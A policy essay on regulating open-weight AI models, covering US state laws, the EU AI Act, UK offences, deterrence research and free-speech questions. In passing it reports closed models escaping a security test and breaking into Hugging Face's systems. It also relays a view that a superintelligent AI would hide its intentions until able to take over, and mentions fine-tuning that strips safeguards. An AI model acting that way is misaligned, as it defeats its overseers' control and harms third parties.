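The comparison works less well if a single attack could kill millions. Suppose ten million people can use a model and one in a million would use it for such an attack, which gives ten attackers on average. The table below uses Bostrom's assumption about how common such people are, but the effects of the ban are invented.

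| Share of ordinary users stopped | Share of attackers stopped | Average number of attackers left | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 99% |

The ban in the last row barely changes the risk, though officials who measured it by the number of users would consider it a great success. Attackers have more reason than other people to look for a copy, so a ban will probably stop a smaller share of them. Some would still give up because they lack patience or technical skill. Mishcon de Reya expects restrictions to hinder less capable attackers but to do very little against those who can train a model themselves or steal one.

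To end all use of a model after its release, the authorities would have to find every copy. Even the largest model fits on an external drive, and a computer can run a smaller one without an internet connection. Finding every copy would mean searching homes or requiring monitoring software on everyone's devices, and even that could miss a computer kept offline. Criminal penalties could reduce the number of copies without routine monitoring, but some people would take the risk.

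Howard's claim that effective control requires surveillance of all computers is therefore right if the aim is to ensure that nobody has a model that is already public. A government that only wants far fewer people to use the model does not need to monitor every computer.

### Foreign developers and irreversible mistakes

Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish the strongest open models, and an American release rule does not bind them. The Open Source Initiative argues that cutting Americans off from these models would leave them available to everyone else and make it harder for American researchers to examine them. According to an article on Just Security, export controls on open models would likely be porous, and the Biden administration's controls on model weights covered only closed models.

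One reply is to make it harder for foreign developers to train such models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the rule restricts chip sales to certain data centres abroad. These controls can delay a dangerous model without affecting anyone's laptop, but they don't stop a developer that still has enough chips from releasing its weights.

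The other reply is an agreement with China. Amodei says safety testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because it has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. MacCarthy would give Chinese developers a further incentive by making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market. This could have some effect, because most of the leading Chinese developers also sell hosted access to their models. It would put little pressure on a company that did not need American customers or a state that wanted to do harm.

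Even a global agreement would have to work almost perfectly. If ten developers could each build a catastrophically dangerous model, and each had a 5% chance per year of publishing it or losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Supporters of open weights can reply that keeping models closed does not remove the danger either. Mishcon de Reya recounts that closed OpenAI models escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The firm thinks closed weights may delay the long-term outcome but will not change it, and that people should instead build systems that stay secure when attackers have capable AI.

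That advice suits software, which defenders can often repair within days or weeks. It helps less with a new biological virus, if Amodei is right that a defence would take years. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average. If a closed model were the first found able to help create such a virus, and foreign developers kept publishing at that pace, an open model with the same ability could be available for download long before a defence was ready.

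## Whom do the AI laws in force bind?

A person who runs a downloaded model at home for their own purposes has no duties under the main AI laws that American states and the European Union have passed. They don't have to register the model, test it or tell anyone what they do with it. These laws, like China's rules on generative AI, apply mainly to companies that train large models and offer them to others.

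| Law | When its duties start | What triggers them | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same | Same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | About 10²³ FLOP, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Companies that put the model on the EU market |
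| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in China | The service provider |

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if their group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Frontier developers must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only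 from large developers.

Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. A large developer must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases the weights. But the law does not let the state stop the release, even if the assessments show severe risks.

SB 53 is also weak on theft. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it requires them to report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. By then, copies of a dangerous model might be on thousands of private computers.

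New York's RAISE Act at first went further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what the amendments removed, including a ban on deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a company from publishing weights. The original law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and distilled models can be small enough to run on a laptop. The amended law copies California's threshold, so a company can publish a small distilled model without the risk summaries required for a large one.

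The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* did not regulate ordinary users as a class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The amended text does not regulate them as a class either. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and large developers to file a statement of who owns them.

Illinois restored an audit requirement that New York had dropped. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. The auditors will examine the companies' own records and controls, so even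 this stricter law does not involve inspecting users.

The threshold leaves out some models that people already run at home. Training gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about a twentieth of the computation that these states' laws set as the threshold for a frontier model.

### Can a hobbyist become a frontier developer?

All three laws add the computation used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Someone who downloaded a model just above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuned it for an afternoon would therefore have a model whose total was also above the threshold.

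California and New York avoid this result through their definition of a developer, which covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A gaming card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds

or about 32,000 years. The wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, is less clear. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and doesn't spell out that the person must have supplied all of that power. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them.

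Even on the broadest reading, a hobbyist would only have to report any catastrophe, avoid misleading statements about the modified model's risks and, if they gave the model to others, publish a short description. The main penalties in all three states apply only to large developers.

One other clause is loosely drafted. New York and Illinois let the regulator penalise "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. Read alone, this could include someone running downloaded weights at home. But only large frontier developers have a duty to file the statement, so a court would probably limit the penalty to them.

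### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

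Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they publish the weights and architecture under a licence that allows free use, modification and redistribution, and don't charge for the model, they can skip the technical documentation. Those based outside the EU also needn't appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a very large model has the same safety duties as one that sells access. It will have more trouble meeting some of them, because it can't see the incidents it is supposed to track.

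Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that would stop only the provider's own distribution.

Users' duties depend on why they use AI. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who asks a local model for medical advice or writes a novel with it therefore has no deployer duties.

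A business that runs the same model on the same laptop may have duties under the Act. If it builds a tool for screening job applicants, it will be operating what the Act calls a high-risk system, and it must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if it controls them. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the start of these duties. This is compulsory record-keeping on a private computer, but it is far from general surveillance, because it applies only when the business uses the system for purposes such as screening applicants, and the business keeps the records itself.

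A person who modifies a model can become its provider, but the threshold is high. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set it at one-third of the computation used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 530 years on the gaming card. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold becomes one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Even the lower threshold would take the card more than ten years to reach. The person would also have to put the result on the market, so someone who kept it at home would not become a provider.

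This test measures computation, which is a poor guide to danger. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 1/2,500 as much computation as the lowest of these thresholds.

### The European amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly to delay and simplify it. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule while those for high-risk systems were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2.

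Providers may not market a system meant for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use AI to make the material, so using a poorly protected model for something lawful remains legal. Someone who makes such images purely for personal reasons probably isn't a deployer, though the conduct may still be a crime under other laws.

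The legislators' explanation of the ban treats hosted and downloadable models differently. If a provider keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, reasonable safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse. If someone gets round the safeguards, the corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The ban therefore encourages some monitoring of people who use hosted image generators, without requiring open-source developers to monitor people who run downloaded models.

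### Chinese services and American chips

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services similarly apply to those who offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a provider finds a user breaking the law, it must act against the user, keep records and inform the authorities. A person running downloaded weights has no provider to report them, although China's other laws on online content still apply to what they publish.

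American chip rules regulate sales and exports. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026 that the new rule on remote access requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This rule affects chip sellers and data-centre operators. Export rules affect someone with a graphics card at home only if they send a controlled card abroad.

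The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May, two days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would go beyond transparency and let the government block a model. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major ones were under consideration in early December, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

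Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate group of senators was discussing a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, with appeals to the federal courts.

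For open weights, the timing of a block matters more than its legal form. An approval requirement like Schiff's would apply before publication, so enforcing it would not depend on checking home computers. A power to block models would be as useful only if the regulator also used it before publication.

Liability is harder to fit to open release. If a developer has to pay when a stranger removes its model's safeguards and someone uses the result in an attack, it carries a risk from every modification anyone makes, without being able to see, price or prevent them. Many companies would stop publishing weights. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should follow what a developer knows and controls, and should not broadly require it to monitor what others do with its work. Liability could also encourage surveillance, since a developer responsible for all later uses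 would have a reason to build in a way to track them.

The counterargument is that removing safeguards is cheap and predictable. A developer that publishes a model capable of helping to make a virus should expect somebody to fine-tune it for that purpose, and the victims will rarely be able to recover compensation from that person. A compromise would hold developers responsible for dangers they could have found by fine-tuning the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but not for abilities somebody else later added at great expense.

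Legislators elsewhere have partly accepted the objection. New York's law allows a large developer to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. In April 2026 the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) urged the EU not to hold open-source providers liable for misuse by others if they had taken appropriate precautions and their systems did not explicitly facilitate abusive images. The European ban comes close to this position. Under it, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", which suggests a provider would not be at fault merely because someone had retrained its model.

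### Have the laws expanded?

The record so far gives little support to the prediction that controls on AI will keep growing until they reach private computers. New York removed the ban on risky releases from its AI law before the law took effect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53's supporters had responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

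But the California Legislature also wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The agency is instructed to keep them aimed at the frontier, which would tend to raise the threshold. A legislature worried about what older models could do would have to lower it, and if it went low enough, the law would apply to developers of models that fit on a laptop.

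Legislators have also imposed duties on the software of private devices for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires companies that supply operating systems to ask for a user's age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. Developers of Linux and other open-source systems objected that many of these systems have no central accounts and no way to comply. Slater reports that lawmakers responded with an exemption for software that people may freely copy, redistribute and modify. A rule requiring operating systems to check for forbidden AI models would meet the same difficulty, but exempting open-source systems would defeat its purpose.

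For several years, lawmakers have regulated AI by placing duties on developers, sellers and service providers. This is evidence against the claim that AI regulation inevitably leads to watching everyone's computer. It is weaker evidence about limits on local use, because hardly any government has tried to impose them, apart from narrow measures such as Britain's offence on AI tools for making abuse images. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU let people keep and run any weights they have downloaded, so their success or failure cannot show whether a state could prevent this without monitoring private computers.

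## Can penalties after the fact replace monitoring?

A government could ban certain models or uses and punish the offenders it happened to catch, without routinely checking anyone's computer. Such a ban would probably deter most businesses and many individuals. It would do much less to stop someone planning a mass killing, and its deterrent effect depends on people thinking they might get caught.

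### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who weighs costs and benefits will break a law only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so a law deters that person when

chance of punishment × penalty > gain

Suppose that running a banned model is worth $500 a year to its owner and that the fine is $50,000. The fine deters the owner only if the chance of punishment exceeds 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1% a year. If a million people keep the model, police have to catch more than 10,000 of them every year. If they catch only 1,000, the chance is 0.1%, and deterrence requires a fine of more than $500,000, which most people could not pay.

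In this formula, doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of punishment, but real offenders don't respond that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of arrest deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. He found good evidence that putting more police in high-crime areas reduces crime, but little evidence that lengthening already long sentences does. Deterrence also depends on the chance of punishment that potential offenders perceive, which may be far from the true one.

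Part of the reason may be that the later years of a long sentence seem distant. If an offender gives each year in prison 80% of the weight of the year before, ten years count as about 4.5 and twenty years as about 4.9. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty then adds only 11% to the expected penalty, while doubling the chance of arrest doubles it.

This is a problem for any law against something people do unseen at home. Police patrols make arrest more likely for crimes on the street, but not for someone using a laptop indoors. If people ignore the law, the government can raise the penalty, which does little to deter them, or raise the chance of detection, which for purely private use would eventually mean monitoring computers.

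It could also reduce the gain from breaking the ban. If a legal hosted service did nearly the same job, so that the banned model was worth only $50 a year more, a chance of a penalty just above 0.1% would be enough to deter people. But this wouldn't work for people who run models locally to keep companies from seeing their prompts.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which means anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for helping to create them. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so a file of AI model weights can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

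The offence doesn't cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it targets people who optimise models to produce child abuse images, for instance by training them on such images or on pictures of a particular child, and will not criminalise AI developers. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had. They also have one if somebody sent them the model unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A website that unknowingly stores such a model for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it finds out.

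The Act became law on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. But the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself lets ministers choose when this offence starts, and the official online copy still marked it as not in force in late August. A Ministry of Justice notice in November, summarised in Powell's *MOJ circular*, announced the start of several other offences under the Act but did not mention this one. On that evidence, prosecutors have not yet been able to use the offence, so no cases show how well it works.

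### How police find people who possess illegal files

Existing offences show how police would probably enforce the new one. The study *Legal challenges in tackling AI generated child sexual abuse material* describes the first English case over images made with generative AI, which ended in an 18-year prison sentence. The offender, Hugh Nelson, made images to order. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* reports that his customers were mostly fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours of the children. Police caught Nelson after he offered his services to an undercover officer in an online chat. His sentence also covered encouraging others to rape children, so it is not typical for making or possessing images.

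Other cases begin with a tip from an online platform. New regulations require certain services to report the abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. In November the government announced that pornography sites would have to use hash matching, which compares content with a database of known illegal material, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). With a good tip, police can get a warrant, seize the suspect's devices and search them.

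Police can therefore enforce a possession offence without putting software on everybody's computer. But they rely heavily on compulsory monitoring of websites, and on offenders who trade files or talk to strangers. Platforms and undercover officers can't detect someone who makes images at home and never shares them. Nor could they detect someone who quietly ran a forbidden language model.

The Act also lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images. A scan of about 15 seconds then looks for images that police already have on file. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% produced useful intelligence, presumably because the officers had chosen likely suspects.

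This check is compulsory, but it applies only to suspects, so it is not endpoint surveillance. A similar scan could look for known model files, although it would miss many altered copies. The technology would work as well on every traveller, and only the legal requirement of reasonable suspicion prevents that wider use. Parliament could remove the requirement, so people who worry about controls expanding have some reason to watch for changes to it.

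Penalties have not stopped the spread of AI-made abuse images, which were already illegal in Britain. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, counted 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore nearly tripled. However, the charity finds material from all over the world, and its count depends partly on where it looks. More people in Britain might also have offended if the law had been weaker.

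### Senator Hawley's import ban

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley proposed much heavier penalties for a much wider range of products. Many people understood the bill the way 404 Media's headline described it, *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The article put the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both.

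The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The definition covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities and expressly includes software, but the import ban does not mention downloading or DeepSeek. People who wilfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties in the existing export-control law.

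404 Media's reading is therefore plausible, at least for someone who downloads weights from a Chinese server. It is less clear whether copying a model from a computer already in the United States would count as importing it. The import ban also does not prohibit possession, so people who had downloaded DeepSeek before the ban took effect could apparently have kept using it. The summary from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, does not mention individual users and concentrates on trade, research and investment.

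Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told 404 Media that the penalties in Hawley's bill could ruin researchers and users. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. By mid-2026, the wtfvote.us page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed no further action.

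If the bill had passed, it would probably have stopped most American companies from adopting new Chinese models, since an auditor or a former employee could have exposed them. The penalty for a hobbyist would have been severe but very unlikely to be imposed, partly because prosecutors and juries might have hesitated to send someone to prison for downloading a chatbot. The British offence avoids this reluctance because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to keep an abuse-image generator. A ban on possessing general-purpose models would still meet it, and in the United States the ban might also conflict with the right to free speech.

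A government could instead let people keep any model but add a heavy penalty for using an unapproved one to commit a crime. American law similarly adds at least five years to the sentence of a person who carries a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime. Police would examine a computer only when they had a crime to investigate, so other users would keep their privacy. But the police would have to show which model the offender had used. That might be difficult, because no provider keeps a record of local use and the offender could delete the files.

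### Fines and lawsuits for file sharing

Tens of millions of people have broken copyright law on their own computers, and governments and companies have tried hard to deter them. MacCarthy cites copyright as a ban that governments maintain even though some people evade it. Economists have measured how well the enforcement worked.

American record companies began suing individual file sharers in September 2003 and had taken legal action against about 35,000 people by the time they announced an end to the campaign in 2008. In surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of that year. Some people may have stopped admitting it, and Apple's legal music store, which opened that April, may also have contributed to the drop. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee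 et al., 2006) did not rely on self-reports and instead tracked what more than 2,000 people shared. Those who shared the most files, and were the most likely targets, cut back more than the others, but plenty of music remained available on the networks.

A 2009 French law, known as HADOPI after the agency that administered it, used warnings and penalties to deter illegal file sharing. A contractor for the copyright owners joined file-sharing networks and recorded the internet addresses of computers offering songs or films. The agency got the subscribers' names from their internet providers and sent them warnings. After a third warning, a court could fine the subscriber up to €1,500 and suspend their connection for up to a month.

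In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014), Danaher and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in five other European countries. They estimated that the law raised song sales by 22.5% and album sales by 25%. Sales rose most in the most heavily pirated genres, which supports the law being the cause. The increase began while the public was still debating the law, well before the agency sent any warnings, so people were reacting to what they expected.

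Arnold and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (2014). In their survey of 2,000 French internet users, the law had not deterred people from piracy or made pirates download less. People who knew many other pirates were more likely to use channels that the agency did not monitor. The two studies measured different things, and both could be right if the law persuaded some casual users to buy more music while committed pirates kept pirating. The threat of suspension was also rarely carried out. By the time the government abolished suspensions in July 2013, the agency had sent more than a million warnings, and courts had ordered one suspension.

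The clearest evidence on certainty of punishment comes from Sweden, which in April 2009 made it easier for copyright owners to identify file sharers. Adermon and Liang found in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014) that in the first six months, internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities did little to enforce the law. People seem to have overestimated the risk at first and then learned how small it was.

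A ban on local AI models might follow the same course, with use falling sharply and then recovering if there were few prosecutions. Use of the models would also be harder to detect than file sharing was. Investigators found file sharers through the internet addresses they had to reveal to strangers. People who download or share weights over BitTorrent reveal their addresses in the same way, so a ban on distribution could work about as well as the copyright campaigns did. But someone who already has the file can run the model without sending anything over the internet.

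### When one offence is too many

Penalties work best against frequent, limited harms. Suppose 10,000 people a year use local models to commit frauds costing $10,000 each, and a new penalty halves the number of frauds. Victims would lose $50 million less a year. Police would still miss many offenders, but each would do limited damage, and the government could adjust the law as it learns.

Penalties are much less likely to deter attacks that could kill millions, and Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, would ignore them altogether. An attacker who expects to die, or who lives in a country that won't arrest them, has little to fear from a prison sentence.

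A possession offence can still help, because it lets police act before an attack. If they learn that someone planning one has a forbidden model, they can arrest that person without waiting for proof of the whole plot. Attackers may also be easier to find than hobbyists who only run the model, because they may buy laboratory equipment, recruit helpers or ask suspicious questions. But police would have to find every attacker, and if there were ten, at least one would probably get through even if police had a 90% chance of stopping each.

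Penalties are more useful against the people who supply the attackers. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and sells the result usually wants money or attention and has to advertise, so they are much more likely to be arrested and to fear it. Penalizing suppliers could prevent some attacks by people who lack the skill to modify a model themselves, but it would not recall copies already sold.

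### Should governments wait for a first incident?

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on open weights, Scott Alexander argues that supporters of AI safety should not use up their political influence trying to ban open-weight models now. He expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable and that governments will act after the first serious harm. He thinks the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily accepts drastic measures once one has begun, as with the September 11 attacks and COVID. He therefore concludes that people should fight for early action only where waiting for a first incident would be too late.

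Alexander thinks waiting until a superintelligent AI tries to take over would be too late, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But he thinks that if hackers used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

He finds bioterrorism more worrying, but notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. Common agents such as anthrax and ricin are also hard to use on a large scale. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Somebody might then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

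Alexander himself gives the best argument against this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI may move from the first of those stages to the second before anyone attempts an attack. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would probably alarm the public enough.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those assumptions. If attacks that could serve as a warning happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, and the period between the two stages lasts *T* years, the chance of getting no warning is

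e^(−*rT*)

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective requires about nine doublings. That would take three years if effectiveness doubled every four months, and one year if it doubled about every six weeks. The attack rates in the table are invented.

| Warning attacks per year | No warning in one year | No warning in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 61% | 22% |
| One | 37% | 5% |
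| Four | 2% | Almost 0% |

Alexander's plan looks reasonable in the last row but reckless in the first. It also depends on people realising that AI was involved in an attack. If the attacker used a local model, investigators might learn this only by finding the computer with the files still on it, so some early attacks might pass as ordinary crimes. Hacking would provide more dependable warnings because it happens constantly, but a ban prompted by hacking would have to come before anyone published a model that could help with a much deadlier biological attack.

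Such a ban would also leave existing copies in people's hands. If the model used in the first incident could also help with a far worse attack, anyone who kept a copy could still use it for that.

Waiting lets people keep the benefits of open weights in the meantime and gives defenders of open weights a chance to show that good uses can outweigh the bad. Alexander thinks they deserve that chance, though he would be shocked if they succeeded. But people who oppose surveillance have reason to worry about his plan. He expects governments to panic after an attack, and a panicking government might not stop at banning new releases if it knew that thousands of people still had the model at home.

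## Are model weights protected speech, and could owning them be banned?

An American law against publishing, hosting or keeping a model would almost certainly be challenged under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The outcome would depend heavily on whether model weights count as speech, which no court has decided. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unclear and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. Searching people's devices for forbidden models would raise a separate problem under privacy law, even if weights are not speech.

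### Encryption, DVDs and printable guns

Courts have argued since the 1990s about whether computer code is speech. Programmers write source code, which people can read. Software converts it into object code, which computers run and people can barely read. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviewed the three leading cases.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. They gave no opinion on object code. The court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place. An article in Lawfare points out that the ruling has no legal force, although other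 courts have cited it widely.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and treated all source code as protected. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In its view, a court should consider what the code does only when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that both source code and object code can be speech when they inform another programmer, but that an instruction to a computer never is. It upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did to DVDs. None of these three cases, which people often cite for the idea that code is speech, ended with a binding appellate ruling that struck down a restriction on code.

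Krause's own case concerned Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered manufacturer. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against it. The court held that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, and that anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. It said courts should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, its purpose, what it communicates and who is communicating with whom.

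Krause rejects the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thinks navigation charts are a closer comparison, because they convey information but courts have treated them as tools, like a compass. The company had not explained what its various files did, so the court upheld the dismissal of its case without deciding whether the files were speech.

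Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good for technology companies because the court accepted that code can be speech. But the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit's test contradicts *Junger* and forces people to supply an expert's account of a new technology before a judge will consider their rights. It also reports that a federal court in Florida adopted the test within two weeks of the ruling. The Supreme Court ordered New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026), but the Court often asks for a response and then declines to hear the case.

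### Are weights more like a film or a machine?

The case for protecting model weights as speech starts with the fact that a language model's weights hold, in compressed form, much of what it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

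The fact that nobody can read model weights doesn't settle whether they are speech. A digital film is also a long file of numbers that nobody reads, and it is speech because a player turns it into something people watch. The stronger objection is that a film's makers chose what it shows, while no one at an AI company chose the individual weights, and what the model produces depends on what the user asks. Most people who download a model want it to do work for them and have no interest in the numbers.

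Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objections to it were quite weak.

Under the Third Circuit's test, whether model weights are protected speech could depend on the circumstances. A researcher who publishes a small model's weights with a paper on how the model does addition has a fairly good claim, because other researchers will examine the weights to follow the argument. A company that uploads a 1.5 TB file so that people can run a coding assistant has a weaker claim. Under *Junger*, a court might protect both, although that case was about source code, which people can read.

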